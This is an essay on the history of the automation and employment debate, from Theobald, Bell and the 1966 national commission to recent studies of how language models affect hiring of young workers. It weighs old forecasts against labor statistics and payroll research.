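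The economist Stephen Rousseas answered both men in the next round of the Partisan Review debate. He argued that Theobald had confused abundance with the absence of scarcity. To an economist, "scarcity" means that labor, land and machines are limited and cost something, so using them for one purpose leaves less for another. A rich society with plenty to eat still has to make these choices. Theobald had also cited farm surpluses as evidence of abundance, but Rousseas blamed them on politics, since every state has two senators however few people live there.

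Rousseas was right about the word, and Theobald did not hold the extreme view consistently. In the same essay where he promised "effectively unlimited quantities" of goods, he wrote that mankind's survival required "maximum economy in the use of raw materials".

The $60 billion figure was plausible. It was a little under a tenth of the national product, and Bell, who thought the idea of a push-button economy was a fallacy, estimated in The New York Review of Books that running every plant at full capacity would add 7 or 8 percent. The two men nearly agreed on the amount of slack but disagreed about what it meant. An economy that could produce a tenth more is wasting a good deal, but its potential output is not close to unlimited. Bell pointed out that even the modest goals for health, education, cities and transport set by a commission under President Eisenhower would cost more than the entire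 national product projected for 1975.

Theobald's forecasts of capacity were also fairly ordinary. He expected that the economy could add at least $30 billion of output a year in 1964 and $150 billion a year by the end of the century. Those figures imply steady growth of about 4.6 percent a year, almost exactly the rate Bell thought necessary just to keep unemployment from rising.

Theobald had written that no conceivable growth rate would prevent rising unemployment. Rousseas replied that public policy "can achieve full employment at any growth rate", including zero, but he did not explain how. If productivity rose by 3.6 percent a year and output did not grow, everybody could keep a job only if the work week fell from 40 hours to about 28 in ten years. This is possible, and Americans had already taken part of their productivity gains in shorter hours and longer vacations, but never nearly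 so fast.

In 1963 Heilbroner ridiculed Theobald's guaranteed income as a "Magic Rejuvenation Pill" and "an intellectual bagatelle", but the next year he signed the memorandum demanding one. In 1966 he held that it could wait for the long run, which Theobald called a delaying tactic. Heilbroner had wanted to know more about how technology and markets would interact. Theobald answered with predictions about a more politically active population instead of new employment figures.

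Heilbroner defended the idea of a ceiling on demand with Simon's own projection of an average family income of $28,000 after the turn of the century. In a passage that Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) reproduces, he extended the same 3 percent growth to $56,000 by 2025 and $224,000 by about 2066, a century after he was writing, and asked whether demand would not reach its limit somewhere along the way. If it did, output would stop growing while productivity kept rising, as in the zero-growth case. Whether or not the machines could think, the choice would then be between shorter hours and fewer workers.

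### The 1966 Commission

Congress established the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. Bell was one of its fourteen members, along with Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas J. Watson of IBM. In November 1965, Bell previewed the commission's findings on technology. The studies and expert opinion it had gathered indicated that technology not yet in use would have no substantial effect on the economy before 1975, and that technology not yet known would have none before 1985. These findings supported Bell's earlier argument that productivity was not accelerating dramatically and that the problem was demand.

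The Commission reported in 1966, and a review in The New York Review of Books that December explained its reasoning. Rising productivity and a growing labor force increase what the economy can produce at full employment. If private spending is too low to buy all of it, the government can make up the difference by spending more or taxing less. As long as it does so, the only people technology leaves without work are those who cannot or will not move from declining occupations into growing ones. The Commission nevertheless suggested that Congress study a negative income tax, under which the government would pay families whose income fell below a minimum. This was fairly close to what Theobald proposed, although the Commission did not accept his claim that machines would replace labor.

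The reviewer was not satisfied, and imagined a National (Horse) Commission meeting in 1907. It would have found that the number of working horses had risen steadily and that each horse was eating more oats, then calculated how much demand had to grow to employ future horses. Once tractors arrived, farm output rose while the number of horses fell, so output per horse would have soared just as horses were losing their jobs. No amount of deficit spending could have saved those jobs, because farmers would have spent the extra money on tractors. Seligman had likewise calculated how much more the country needed to produce and assumed that employers would need people to produce it.

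## Employment and machine thinking since 1964

Seligman had assumed that producing more would require more workers, and for the rest of the 1960s it did. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employment rose by 8.6 million between 1964 and 1969, and unemployment fell from 5.2 to 3.5 percent. But Theobald's prediction about people who would never hold an ordinary job was about those born in the 1950s and 1960s, the oldest of whom were fourteen in 1964. By 2000 they were between 31 and 50, the ages when people are most likely to work.

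| | People employed | Share of adults employed | Share working or looking for work | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 69.3 million | 55.7% | 58.7% | 5.2% |
| 1969 | 77.9 million | 58.0% | 60.1% | 3.5% |
| 2000 | 136.9 million | 64.4% | 67.1% | 4.0% |
| October 2026 | 163.6 million | 59.3% | 61.9% | 4.1% |

Here, "adults" means civilians aged 16 and over. The October figures come from *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau's monthly release. In November, unemployment fell to 4 percent even though payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

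Unlike employment totals, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 can show whether particular people ever worked, because its interviewers have followed the same Americans, born between 1957 and 1964, for most of their lives. These people held an average of 12.7 jobs between the ages of 18 and 56. Many of the jobs were short ones early in life, and a minority may have hardly worked, but the average makes it very unlikely that a large proportion never had a job.

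The totals also hide a rise in women's participation in the labor force, from 39 percent in 1964 to 60 percent in 2000, and a fall in men's, from 81 to 75 percent. Theobald would probably have called many of the men outside the labor force discouraged. Some were, but others had retired early or stayed in school. The share of adults with jobs has fallen since 2000 mostly because more Americans are now past retirement age. Among people aged 25 to 54, 80.7 percent had jobs in November 2026 (Berger, 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*), compared with 81.5 percent in 2000.

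Theobald's estimate of 8 million people without work was about 11 percent of the 1964 labor force. A similarly generous count for October 2026 equals about 10.5 percent. It includes 7.1 million unemployed people, 6.0 million outside the labor force who wanted a job, and 4.8 million part-timers who wanted full-time work. Only 448,000 people had recently looked for work and then stopped because they believed there were no jobs for them. Theobald expected the problem to grow continuously, but even by his standard it is about as large as it was in 1964.

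The Vietnam War complicates the comparison with 1969. It raised government spending, and the armed forces had about 800,000 more members than in 1964, many of them young men who might otherwise have been looking for work. If all 800,000 had been unemployed civilians instead, the 1969 rate would have been about 4.5 percent, still well below the 1964 rate. Unemployment had already fallen to 4.5 percent in 1965, after a large tax cut and before most of the military buildup.

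No similar calculation can remove the effect of war spending on demand. But the economist who asked in 1965 whether unemployment would survive another Korean War was pointing to that effect. If machines had been ready to fill the new openings, as Theobald and Boggs maintained, employers would have met military orders by using machines more and creating few jobs. Instead, they hired people, as they did again in the late 1990s, when there was no large war.

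### Routine tasks

Theobald's prediction about repetitive tasks was much more accurate than his prediction about jobs. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2003) tested a similar idea in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. Sorting parts is a routine manual task, and bookkeeping is a routine mental one. Driving a truck and cleaning a building are non-routine manual tasks, while diagnosing an illness and managing staff are non-routine mental ones.

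They measured these tasks by combining the Labor Department's descriptions of occupations with census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. Industries that adopted computers faster moved more of their labor out of routine tasks, both manual and mental, and into solving problems and dealing with people. The same shift occurred within occupations, so people who kept the same job title spent their time differently. The relationship was weak in the 1960s, before computers were common, and Theobald had identified a real change about ten years before it appeared in the data.

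Autor, Levy and Murnane also explained why the other work grew. When computers do calculations cheaply, people who can interpret the results become more useful because they have more to interpret. Computers did not make janitors more useful in this way, but they did not replace them either, because nobody could write down rules for cleaning an unfamiliar room.

Routine work follows rules that can be stated, and it only partly overlaps with repetitive work. A truck driver repeats the same trip every day, but no programmer in 1964 could have listed what to do in every situation on the road. An insurance calculation is routine even if an office makes it only once in ten years. People's work was protected because nobody could state the rules for it, and variety was only a rough sign of that. This protection lasts only as long as programmers have to supply the rules.

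### Bank tellers

Michael had doubted that service industries would absorb workers who lost factory jobs. He thought service work would become self-service, be taken over by machines, or disappear. One of his examples was an "electronic sales girl" at Macy's, a machine that sold 36 different items, took one- and five-dollar bills, gave change and rejected counterfeits. He also expected fingerprint-reading computers to replace bank tellers.

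Cash machines arrived in the United States in 1969. They identified customers by a plastic card and later a secret number, which was much easier than reading fingerprints. This fits Michael's point that designers often change the task instead of building a machine to do it the old way. *Toil and Technology*, by the economist James Bessen (2015), reports that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Tellers did not disappear, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

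These figures imply a small fall in teller jobs, although they are often quoted as proof that automation creates jobs. If there were 100 branches with 20 tellers each at the start, they employed 2,000 tellers. At the end, 143 branches with 13 tellers each employed 1,859, or 7 percent fewer. The new branches made up for most of the loss, and deregulation was partly responsible for them because it let banks expand into places where the law had kept them out.

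Teller employment in the United States later fell, from about 560,000 in 2010 to roughly 350,000 in 2023. Cash machines had taken over part of the teller's work and made the rest cheaper to provide, but once customers could pay bills and deposit checks by phone, they had less reason to visit a branch, and banks closed many branches. Michael was wrong about his twenty years, and hundreds of thousands of tellers still have jobs, but he may have been right that machines would reduce their number.

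### When machines began to think like middle-level staff

Michael predicted in 1962 that machines outside the laboratory would do creditable original thinking within twenty years. By 1982, some machines did expert work. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to choose compatible parts for customers' orders. XCON was in commercial use, but it followed thousands of rules that people had written for it and was useless for anything else. Michael had reported a similar success in 1962, writing that automatic analysis could already diagnose brain malfunction as well as a highly trained doctor. Neither program brought machines much closer to doing a middle manager's whole job.

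Language models avoided this obstacle because they learn from examples, mostly text, so nobody has to write down the rules. They then improved very fast. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of AI and employment by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), notes that scores on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024.

They also cited a 2025 test from OpenAI that comes close to Michael's standard. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, and other professionals compared human and model results without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as the human expert's or better nearly half the time. The tasks were well defined and came with the necessary material, whereas an office worker often has to find out what the task is. But the test compared the models with people who had many years'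 experience, while Michael asked only for thinking as good as that of most middle-level staff.

Originality is harder to judge. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and a computer tests them, had devised a new method of assigning work in Google's data centers. The method had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. Together, the two results make it reasonable to say that Michael's forecast came true in 2025, 43 years late. Models have improved greatly since then, so an argument for a later date would have to rest on something other than ability.

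These systems partly match Theobald's description of a cybernated machine. They are flexible, since the same model can draft a contract and correct a program, and they make decisions while carrying out a task. They also need fewer people to direct them than earlier software did. In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic classified 77 percent of business use of its models through its programming interface as automation, meaning that the customer handed over a task instead of working through it with the model.

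Language models are mostly used in offices, with no machinery attached. So far they can do much of an accountant's work but none of a plumber's, whereas Theobald expected machines to take over physical and mental work together. This use of language models is cybernation in Michael's sense but not in Theobald's.

### Hiring since 2022

If such machines are replacing people, the effect should appear first where AI can do most of the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for it in payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for other firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how much of the work a language model could do, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

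They found no sign of widespread job losses across all ages. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 percent. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths, while it rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If it had risen by 10 percent everywhere, the exposed occupations would have had 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022, instead of 89. This shortfall of 19 percent was up from 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

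The 19 percent is a gap between employment in the exposed group and employment in the other, so it does not mean that AI left a fifth of these young people without work. If somebody who would have become a programmer in 2022 became a nurse instead, that widens the gap twice, because it lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms was only about 2 percent lower than in November 2022, although employment had grown in every older age group.

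Firms mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. Base pay showed little sign of adjusting, so the change so far has been in the number of jobs rather than in the falling wages that comparative advantage would allow. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to replace tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with tasks.

In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the three economists suggested that the important boundary may be between codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge. This boundary differs from the one drawn in 2003 between routine and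 nonroutine work. For example, a recent law graduate's work may not be routine, but much of the graduate's knowledge is codified.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026. They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates when compared with recent graduates in earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without a degree. They then added people who wanted a job but were not looking for one, the group Theobald had said was hidden in the official figures. This raised the recent graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

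Both results can be true. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but now waits tables counts as employed in the household survey, while the payroll data show one fewer young analyst. The survey also covers only about 60,000 households, few of which include a recent graduate, so it could easily miss a modest change. The payroll sample is much larger but less representative. It overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it shows a wider gap than national surveys do.

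It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Researchers usually match each occupation's exposure rating with its employment figures, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains. But workers in exposed occupations also tend to have degrees and can often work from home, and many are employed by technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. Any of these factors could reduce hiring in the same occupations at about the same time.

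SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. That timing weakens the AI explanation, because ChatGPT wasn't released until November 30 of that year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of the alternatives. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. It shrank when they allowed for education, but the payroll data don't show why. The market for graduates may have weakened for some unrelated reason, or AI may be best at what graduates learn, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect they were trying to measure.

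Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not would avoid some of these problems, but a company that buys AI may already have been planning to cut staff or expand. A firm may also stop hiring juniors because its managers expect AI to do the work next year. A study that measured the effect only from the firm's first use of AI would miss this earlier drop in hiring.
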